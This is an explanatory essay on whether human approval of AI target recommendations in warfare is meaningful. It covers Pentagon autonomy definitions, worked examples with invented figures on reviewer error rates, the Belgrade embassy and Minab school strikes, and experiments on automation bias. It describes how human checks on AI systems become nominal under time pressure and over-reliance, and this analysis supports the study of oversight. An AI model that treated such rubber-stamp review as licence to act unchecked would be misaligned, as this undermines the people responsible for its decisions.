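# Automation bias, tempo and nominal human approval in AI-assisted targeting

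## What does it mean to call a human-approved strike autonomous?

Target-recommendation systems propose people, objects or places for armed forces to attack and leave approval to a human. They are a type of decision-support system, software that informs or advises human decisions ranging from supply planning to the choice of a weapon. Armed forces in the United States, Ukraine and Israel have all adopted such software for targeting (Nadibaidze, *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, 2024). Most official definitions distinguish target-recommendation systems from autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without human intervention.

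Critics doubt that the distinction between human-approved and autonomous strikes holds in practice. They argue that people with many recommendations to review and little time will approve whatever the software proposes. The strikes would then be de facto autonomous, because the software's recommendations would determine who or what the force attacks, even though a human formally approves each strike.

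### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films men unloading crates from a lorry at a warehouse. Software picks the lorry out of the video almost at once and may link it to phone signals or older satellite images of the same street. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning, now combines several kinds of data in one interface and highlights potential targets on it. People have already shaped the result, although most of them will never hear of this warehouse. They chose where the drone flew, what kinds of object the software looks for and the confidence level required to flag one.

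In the next step, nomination, the software puts the warehouse on a list of candidate targets, perhaps with a score and a suggested weapon. An analyst opens the entry and can discard it, ask for more evidence or pass it on. American doctrine separates vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is accurate (in this case, whether the warehouse really is a weapons store), from validation, which checks whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the force's own rules of engagement. Other forces use different names and a different order, and the sequence varies within a single force depending on the type of operation.

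A military lawyer then advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether the force has taken all feasible precautions. Software may also estimate how many people are nearby. The lawyer can object, but the commander decides whether to approve the strike, refuse it or wait. After approval, the pilot, drone crew or gun battery can still break off the attack if, for example, a school bus pulls up outside.

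Several people can stop this strike, but their checks are not independent, because each person works mostly from the record that the previous one passed along. If the software mistook flour for rockets and the analyst let it through, the lawyer may give sound legal advice about a weapons store that does not exist. Staff can work on a planned target for weeks, but with a moving target they may have only minutes, and one officer may do the work of three.

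### Deference and tempo

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls it one of the best-documented biases in how people interact with automated systems and notes that it grows under the pressure and stress typical of war.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice from a machine, as when an analyst approves a strike on a warehouse although the footage plainly shows sacks of flour. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a family moves in upstairs and nobody looks because no alert appears.

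Reviewers show automation bias when they approve wrong recommendations despite available evidence for rejecting them. Frequent agreement with the software does not prove bias. If 95 of 100 recommendations are right, a reviewer is right to approve those 95, and only approvals of the other five could show bias. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject machine advice that is right.

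Operational tempo is the rate at which a force finds, approves and strikes targets. Armies buy this software largely to raise it. In the joint targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026, planners expect AI to shorten the path from sensor to shooter and "increase the tempo of operations", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026).

A higher tempo does not necessarily shorten review time, the working time a person spends checking one recommendation. Ten analysts who each work ten hours have 6,000 minutes in total, enough to spend an hour on each of 100 recommendations or six minutes on each of 1,000. Hiring more analysts would restore the hour, and a force can also gain speed by cutting delays elsewhere, in moving data or assigning aircraft. A higher tempo shortens review time when the number of recommendations grows faster than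 the number of people checking them, or when commanders want each answer sooner.

### Where the official definitions draw the line

Much of the public argument uses categories from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

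The department classes a weapon system as semi-autonomous even if its software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to operators, prioritizes selected targets and times the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. A target group must also be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so approving "tanks of this model" does not count as selection under the directive.

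These definitions have been stable so far. The first version, from 2012, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), had "human operator" where the 2023 version has only "operator". The change makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, and Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the department had preserved the old definition. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War, his administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

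The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, makes a similar distinction. Bode paraphrases its 2021 definition as covering weapons that identify, track and attack targets without further human intervention. In the ICRC's own account, a person activates the weapon, which then triggers a strike by itself when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place. An officer who approves a strike on one warehouse at one address does choose the target, at least formally. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026), quotes the latest characterisation from the United Nations talks, which also depends on the absence of intervention by a human operator.

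Specialists often describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. Bode sets out three positions, and they line up roughly with the American categories:

| What the person does | Position | US category | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects or approves each target | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No strike |
| Watches and can break off an attack | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The strike goes ahead |
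| Activates the weapon and has no further part | Off the loop | Autonomous | The strike goes ahead |

A system that requires human approval for each strike is normally not classed as autonomous, because an operator has to act for the strike to happen. A system whose strikes go ahead unless a supervisor stops them falls into a different category. Yet an operator who approves every proposal lets through the same strikes as a supervisor who never intervenes.

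The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which may well exempt recommendation software, such as a program that produces a list of buildings and has no weapon attached. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) complains that it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders fits in the Pentagon's categories. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right.

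Calling a weapon autonomous affects how the Pentagon reviews it. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. Weapons that are only semi-autonomous don't need that review.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous does not determine whether it is allowed. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that, contrary to a common misreading, the department's directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The department requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A careless approval might fall short of that standard without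 making the weapon autonomous. But the standard has no agreed definition, as Just Security points out, and it does not apply to software that falls outside the directive.

Whether people call a weapon autonomous already depends a lot on the procedure for using it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that could plausibly qualify as autonomous based on its technical abilities. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target, so forces reportedly use it as a semi-autonomous weapon. If requiring human approval can change how a drone is classified, it matters a good deal whether the operator actually makes a decision.

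### The argument for de facto autonomy

Critics put the case in different ways, and few of them set out every step. In full it runs as follows:

1. **Reviewers defer.** People who check machine recommendations accept wrong ones that they had the evidence to reject.
2. **Volume and time pressure reduce checking.** As recommendations multiply and answers fall due sooner, reviewers examine less evidence for each one, and sometimes none.
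3. **An approval without checking does not change the outcome.** The force strikes the same targets that it would have struck if the software's list had gone straight to the weapons.
4. **A system whose human does not affect the outcome should be classed with autonomous ones.** The role that the human has on paper should not decide the matter.

The first three steps are empirical. Experiments can measure how often reviewers accept bad advice and how a shorter deadline affects them, and records from a war can show how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected. The claim about outcomes can also be false, although it sounds like a truism. A reviewer who checks nothing may still reject some targets on a whim, or delay a strike long enough for the lorry to drive away. Either would change what the force hits, but the approval would still be nominal, because a nominal approval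 is one that does little or nothing to separate right recommendations from wrong ones.

Step 4 is a choice about definitions, so no experiment can settle it. Someone could accept everything critics say about tired, hurried reviewers and still argue that the system is semi-autonomous but badly reviewed, and that the remedy is better reviewers.

The idea is older than the current software. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch counted supervised weapons as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. That is close to step 4, though it concerned people who watch a weapon rather than people who approve a list. Bode warns that the human in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", citing a 2019 article by the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser. Nadibaidze points to reports from Gaza of people who "rubber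 stamp" targets within seconds.

These more recent authors mostly stop short of reclassification. Nadibaidze wants reviewers to have the time and space to deliberate, and Bode prefers to describe a spectrum on which people and machines share agency rather than draw a sharp line between them. Villar comes closer to reclassification. She starts from the AI company Anthropic's refusal, in February 2026, to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In her view, this red line suggests that human authorisation is the main safeguard. She argues that some recommendation systems reduce that authorisation to "nominal input" and can undermine human judgment as much as an autonomous weapon does. But she too keeps the two kinds of system separate, because an autonomous weapon executes an attack while a recommendation system informs a decision, and she does not call for a ban.

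Her reasoning also implies that approval can be nominal without steps 1 and 2. She argues that when software turns raw data into a finished target profile, it leaves out the context that a legal judgment needs. An alert officer with plenty of time would then be no better able to judge the target than a hurried one, unless he could go back to the underlying evidence. Her evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Some systems may well let an analyst open the drone footage behind the warehouse entry, and whether anyone does so again depends on how much they defer to the software and how much time they have.

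The Pentagon bases its argument on the human's formal role. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Critics can accept that someone approved every strike and still question what the approver did. Their best argument for the wider definition is that, without it, a force could avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding a button that somebody always presses. But the department has to classify a weapon before fielding it, based on its design and intended use, while a reviewer's attention changes with the workload, so under the wider definition the same software might count as semi-autonomous in a quiet week and autonomous in a busy one.

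## When does a human approval change which targets are struck?

Critics claim that approving a recommendation without checking it does not change the outcome. Testing this causal claim means comparing the strikes a force carried out with those it would have carried out if nobody had reviewed the software's recommendations. If the two sets match, the review had no effect on who or what the force attacked, however many people signed. Any difference is an effect of the review, though not necessarily a useful one.

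*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, made this kind of comparison. It compared decisions by staff alone, by staff using an algorithm that predicts the risk to a child, and by the algorithm alone. The algorithm never actually decided alone, so the researchers worked out what it would have chosen by assuming that the agency would have investigated the same share of cases, starting with the highest predicted risks. Staff using the algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm alone would have, so their involvement changed which families the agency investigated.

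To isolate the effect of human review, a comparison of strikes with and without it has to keep the software's target list fixed, because a force without reviewers might require a higher confidence score before listing a target. The comparison also has to remove all the human checks at once. If an analyst and a lawyer would each have stopped a strike on a warehouse full of flour, the strike would go ahead only if both were removed, so removing one at a time would miss their combined effect.

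### Three invented reviews

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, some of them wrong about what the target is, as with the flour mistaken for rockets. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they reject, and their false-rejection rate is the share of right ones they reject. Youden's index, which comes from medical testing, measures how well the reviewer tells the two apart by subtracting the false-rejection rate from the catch rate. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one who rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often scores 0.

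All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Case A: careful reviewer | Case B: careless reviewer | Case C: careful reviewer, better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| False-rejection rate | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wrong ones rejected | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Right ones rejected | 45 | 9 | about 5 |
| All vetoes | 125 | 19 | about 13 |
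| Strikes | 875 | 981 | about 987 |
| Wrong strikes | 20 | 90 | 2 |
| Youden's index | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.795 |

Without any review, the force would make 100 wrong strikes in Cases A and B. The careful reviewer in Case A prevents 80 of them but also rejects 45 targets that the force could rightly have struck. The careless reviewer in Case B prevents only 10 wrong strikes, so the approval is nominal by any ordinary standard.

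The careful reviewer in Case C vetoes fewer recommendations than the careless one in Case B, about 13 against 19, because better software leaves much less to catch. In general:

**veto rate = false-rejection rate + (share of recommendations that are wrong × Youden's index)**

For Case B, the veto rate is 1% + (10% × 0.09), or 1.9%. For Case C, it is 0.5% + (1% × 0.795), or about 1.3%. A low veto rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the reviewing is poor or the software is good.

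A high veto rate doesn't show care either. Imagine an officer who rolls an eight-sided die for each recommendation and rejects it whenever a one comes up. On average he vetoes 125, exactly as many as the reviewer in Case A, and the force's strikes differ a good deal from the software's list. But only 12 or 13 of his vetoes fall on wrong recommendations. One strike in ten is still wrong, the same share as if no one had reviewed the recommendations, and his Youden's index is zero.

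The index can also fall below zero, when a reviewer rejects right recommendations more often than wrong ones. The force would then make fewer mistakes without the reviewer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example from outside targeting. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Launching a jet differs from judging a target, but the example shows that human intervention does not always improve the result.

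Youden's index gives a percentage point of catch rate the same weight as a percentage point of false rejections, but few people would weigh a strike on a school equally with a missed chance to hit a lorry. The index also doesn't measure how bad each error is, so the two wrong strikes in Case C count the same whether they hit empty sheds or hospitals.

### How many minutes each target gets

The careful reviewer in Case A needs time to be careful. An upper limit on the average is easy to work out:

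**minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ number of targets**

Twenty people who each work a 12-hour shift have 14,400 minutes in total, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If every target needs two separate checks, they have 7.2 minutes for each check. Two hundred people would have 144 minutes per target. Real review time will be lower, since people also eat, attend briefings and wait for files to load.

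Time can limit the catch rate even when every reviewer is competent and alert. Suppose a proper check takes an hour. Twenty people can check 240 targets properly, and they approve the other 760 without a proper check. If the reviewers pick the 240 at random and do as well on them as the reviewer in Case A, they will catch about 19 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Their catch rate across the whole list falls from 80% to 19%, even though they trust the software no more than before.

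A sensible commander would give difficult targets more time rather than pick at random. The same 14,400 minutes would allow five minutes each for 900 routine targets and 99 minutes each for 100 difficult ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends something similar for civilian systems. It warns that case-by-case approval "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput" and recommends reserving it for high-value decisions or vulnerable people. In targeting, the scheme works only if the wrong recommendations end up among the difficult 100. If the force sorts targets by the software's own confidence score, a wrong recommendation with a high score gets only five minutes of review.

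### Why approvals lose their effect

Return to the warehouse, and suppose an officer has approved the strike although the building holds only flour. At least four quite different explanations are possible:

- **Individual bias.** The drone footage on his screen shows the sacks, he has half an hour, and he is free to say no. He goes along with the software anyway.
- **Orders or quotas.** He notices the sacks, but his superiors have told staff to accept every recommendation above a certain score, or to deliver fifty targets by the evening.
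- **Lack of time.** The footage is one click away, but he has twenty seconds and another forty entries waiting.
- **Lack of other evidence.** He has all afternoon and no orders either way, but all he can see is an address, a score and the label "weapons store", all of which came from the software.

Only the officer in the first situation shows automation bias, because only he had the evidence, time and freedom to reject the recommendation.

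In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which people had evidence against the machine's advice. Students flew a simulated flight with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it had better evidence on the same screen, and nobody had ordered him to obey the aid. Without the gauges, the same wrong response would not be evidence of bias.

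Some specialists use the term "automation bias" more broadly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace it to users, technical design and organisations. To illustrate the organisational causes, they compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human, and they count the AEGIS case as one in which distrust of the automation caused harm. In their view, an organisation's doctrine, training and certification can embed automation bias, so that two forces use similar technology in very different ways.

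An organisation can make its staff more deferential to a machine. Soldiers who hear throughout their training that the machine is nearly always right will probably check it less. But an officer who is ordered to accept its recommendations may approve them without trusting it at all. Calling his approval automation bias wrongly blames his judgement instead of the order, and suggests the wrong remedy. A course on the dangers of over-reliance might help an officer who ignores available footage, but it would not help one who has no footage or only twenty seconds to decide.

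It is harder to distinguish a lack of evidence from automation bias than the warehouse example suggests, because some evidence takes more effort to reach. The relevant evidence may be on the officer's screen, behind two menus, in another unit's archive or in the memory of a colleague who visited the town. An officer who doesn't look at his own screen is plainly relying too much on the software. Whether that is also true of an officer who doesn't call other agencies depends on what his job requires and how much time he has.

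Civilian rules on human oversight haven't settled what a reviewer must do either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that policies reject rubber-stamping but give no standard for when oversight is meaningful. They commonly require people to be able to override the algorithm, to understand how it works and to weigh all the relevant information themselves. An order to accept recommendations removes the freedom to override, but restoring it may not be enough, since the article concludes that most of the evidence shows no improvement in outcomes when people can override the algorithm.

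### Several reviewers, one source

Armed forces usually rely on more than one reviewer. The argument for this comes from engineering. If a component fails one time in ten, three independent components all fail together one time in a thousand. By the same reasoning, three reviewers as good as the one in Case A, any of whom can veto a strike, would let through less than one of the 100 wrong recommendations, where a single reviewer lets through 20.

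The arithmetic holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose that 15 of the 100 wrong recommendations rest on a false entry in a database that all three reviewers consult, so none of them can spot those 15. Each reviewer still catches 80% of the errors, missing the 15 and five others. Together they will catch nearly all of the other 85, but the 15 will get through however many reviewers the force adds.

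Extra reviewers also reject more of the correct recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, and those mistakes are independent, the three together reject about 14%, or 128 targets instead of 45 for one reviewer. Their combined Youden's index is about 0.71, slightly worse than a single reviewer's 0.75.

Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors are competent and independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that when all the jurors see the same evidence, the probability of a correct verdict approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Their theorem concerns majority votes, whereas in a targeting chain one refusal can stop a strike. The same limit still applies, because adding reviewers doesn't help catch an error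 that isn't visible in any of the material they review.

In 1999 an American targeting process failed in this way without any AI. Tenet (1999), then director of the CIA, told Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* that the CIA had nominated the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency but mistaken the Chinese embassy for it. An intelligence officer had the street address and three maps, none of which showed the headquarters. He estimated its position with a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate locations, and his estimate matched the embassy, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

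The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody asked how he had found the building. The file contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They compared the coordinates with a database where an analyst had already entered the same information, which Tenet called "a circular process". Another check, for embassies and other protected sites nearby, used databases that still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address four miles away. Several organisations carried out real checks, but they relied on the same bad data.

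One intelligence officer, who had heard of the nomination by chance, doubted the target because he remembered information from a few years earlier that put the headquarters a block away. He called the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again that night, when the aircraft was already on its way. He never suspected that the building was an embassy, and his warning didn't stop the attack, but he came closer to finding the error than the official reviewers because he knew something that wasn't in the file.

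Even reviewers with good evidence may check less when they know that somebody else is checking too, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all of them students, run a simulated chemical plant in which an automated process needed cross-checking 144 times. People who thought they were solely responsible fully checked it 112 times on average, while those who thought a partner was also checking averaged 85. Pairs covered 125 of the 144 when a check by either partner counted, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone.

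That result is weaker evidence against second reviewers than it may seem. The sample was small, and pairs did check somewhat more on average. If both members of a pair had kept up the solo rate and their lapses had been independent, they would have covered about 137 of the 144, so by this estimate loafing eliminated roughly half of the expected gain. The automation also never failed during the experiment, so Cymek and colleagues measured how often people looked, not how many errors they caught. Skitka did count errors and found no significant difference between students working alone and in pairs, though she had given the second student multiplication problems to do at the same time.

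Making people individually accountable for their checks seems to help them catch failures. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), people who believed a partner was also checking were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect shrank when the researchers said they would track each person's performance and report it back. When six people in a targeting chain sign one form, they may check less carefully, since each can assume the other five have looked.

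People can rely on software as the other checker in the same way. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). US records still listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said that some personnel relied too heavily on the Maven system and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Palantir, which makes the system, replied that identifying deficiencies in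 the intelligence was not its responsibility. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

Relying on the absence of a warning from Maven looks like an error of omission, and so like automation bias, but unnamed officials have described the other causes at Minab too. The database lacked the evidence that the building was a school, and the pace of the campaign left less time for checks. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that commanders also set aside alerts in the military's target-development platform that called for staff to re-verify old records, because they wanted to move faster. If they had acted on the alerts, a reviewer might well have looked at recent pictures of the site. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

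## How strongly do people defer to machine advice, and do soldiers differ?

Critics of target-recommendation systems assume that reviewers often accept wrong recommendations even when they have the evidence to reject them. Psychologists have tested that idea since the 1990s, mostly outside the military. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students on a simulated flight who had a usually reliable computer aid with students who had only the gauges. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events the aid failed to announce and followed recommendations the gauges contradicted.

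*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a research review in a medical informatics journal, sorts automation-bias errors into omission and commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a finding from Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2016), that people made significantly more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

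Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent over-reliance on automation. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot software and found it close to flawless. In an email afterwards, quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, he admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That goes a little beyond the finding they quote, which compares steady accuracy with varying accuracy. Even if they are right, better software can reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose it cuts the wrong recommendations in a list of 1,000 from 100 to 10, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only 40% of them instead of 80%. The force then makes six wrong strikes instead of 20, and the reviewer prevents four instead of 80. His approval therefore has much less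 effect on what the force hits.

### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aeroplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft.

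In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether this advice was right or wrong. They described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still undergoing both.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right about half the time, so it should have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant was. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants changed their answer in about 46% of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

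Some of this was deference to advice in general. People changed their answers most often for the well-trained human analyst. They changed them more often for the algorithm than for the human only when the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

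However, these percentages include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people who knew more about AI judged its advice better, or that they listened to it less. Some evidence supports better judgment. Among participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

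Many participants could also barely do the task. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Many may therefore have had no usable evidence of their own to ignore when they followed the advice. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by taking advice that is right half the time.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, recorded much more deference. Participants played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. They answered, received a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a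 missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that its opinions were random. They reversed most of the identifications it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell sharply:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
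| Identifications reversed when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that changed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, participants deferred as much to an image on a screen as to a life-sized robot in the room. In the second, they changed their identifications slightly more often with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured (67.9%) than with a plain machine that displayed its advice as text (65.1%).

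The task probably explains much of the deference. Participants saw a symbol for less than a second and couldn't look at the marked image again, so they had to rely on memory. They rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100 and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had started out less confident (49) than those who kept it (66). It may be reasonable for someone so unsure to take a second opinion from a machine built to process images.

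The participants relied on the robot more than its accuracy warranted, so Holbrook and colleagues are justified in calling the result overtrust. But the result is weaker evidence of whether reviewers ignore evidence in front of them, because the participants had little information to judge by. They were like an officer who can see only the label "weapons store", not one who can see the sacks of flour in the drone footage. If officers in a real targeting cell have as little information, the experiment suggests that many of them will accept what the software proposes.

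Holbrook and colleagues make no claim that the task resembles real military targeting. They call for tests with military, police and emergency medical staff.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

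The measure of automation bias used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide. Anyone who switched from a right answer to a wrong one had therefore ignored evidence on the screen.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
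| Did not switch after right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of automation-bias rates differ because they are shares of different totals. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the rounds in the first row. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have made an error by following it. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles the rates. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI.

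By either measure, the cadets made the error less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets' adjusted rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), but the whole interval is below the civilians' range of 15.0% to 21.3%.

The cadets' 8.3% error rate covers only those who changed their answer. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then confirmed the mistake, the wrong answer stood but didn't count as automation bias. Comparing the 8.3% with the 20% of wrong recommendations let through by the invented careful reviewer in Case A therefore makes the cadets look better than they should.

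The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept, because most of the cadets' apparent rejections of right advice were probably cases in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. But they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and at that rate right advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times.

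The 44.4% is therefore not a false-rejection rate and can't be used to calculate Youden's index for the cadets. The similar figures for the two groups also don't show that they were equally averse to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

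### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, though they accept that their study cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet about working with AI, and the cadets scored much higher than the civilians on AI background, 0.41 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, in the model that compares the two groups, being at West Point significantly predicted whether people followed wrong advice, while AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores did not.

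Something about the cadets other than their measured knowledge of AI seems to account for most of the difference. It could be military training or West Point's selection of its students. The comparison group came from nine countries and only had to have attended university. Kahn and colleagues didn't test the cadets before their training or assign anyone to it at random. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit, and these volunteers may have been more diligent than the rest.

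The civilians also took the test three years earlier, in 2022, when AI was less familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. The difference in skill seems more important. In practice, the civilians identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds only roughly measure who could use the evidence on the screen.

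The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The description hardly affected the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

In this experiment, the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, and the cadets relied on a description they couldn't check. Trusting a tested system more than an untested one is sensible outside the laboratory, but an officer who hears that targeting software has passed its tests could be misled in the same way if the tests didn't cover the kind of neighbourhood he is looking at.

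### Officers and longer-serving advisers

Cadets haven't yet commanded troops or worked in a targeting cell. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55. Each officer read descriptions of invented military AI systems and rated how much they trusted each one. The systems varied at random in features such as purpose, accuracy, degree of autonomy and expected civilian deaths.

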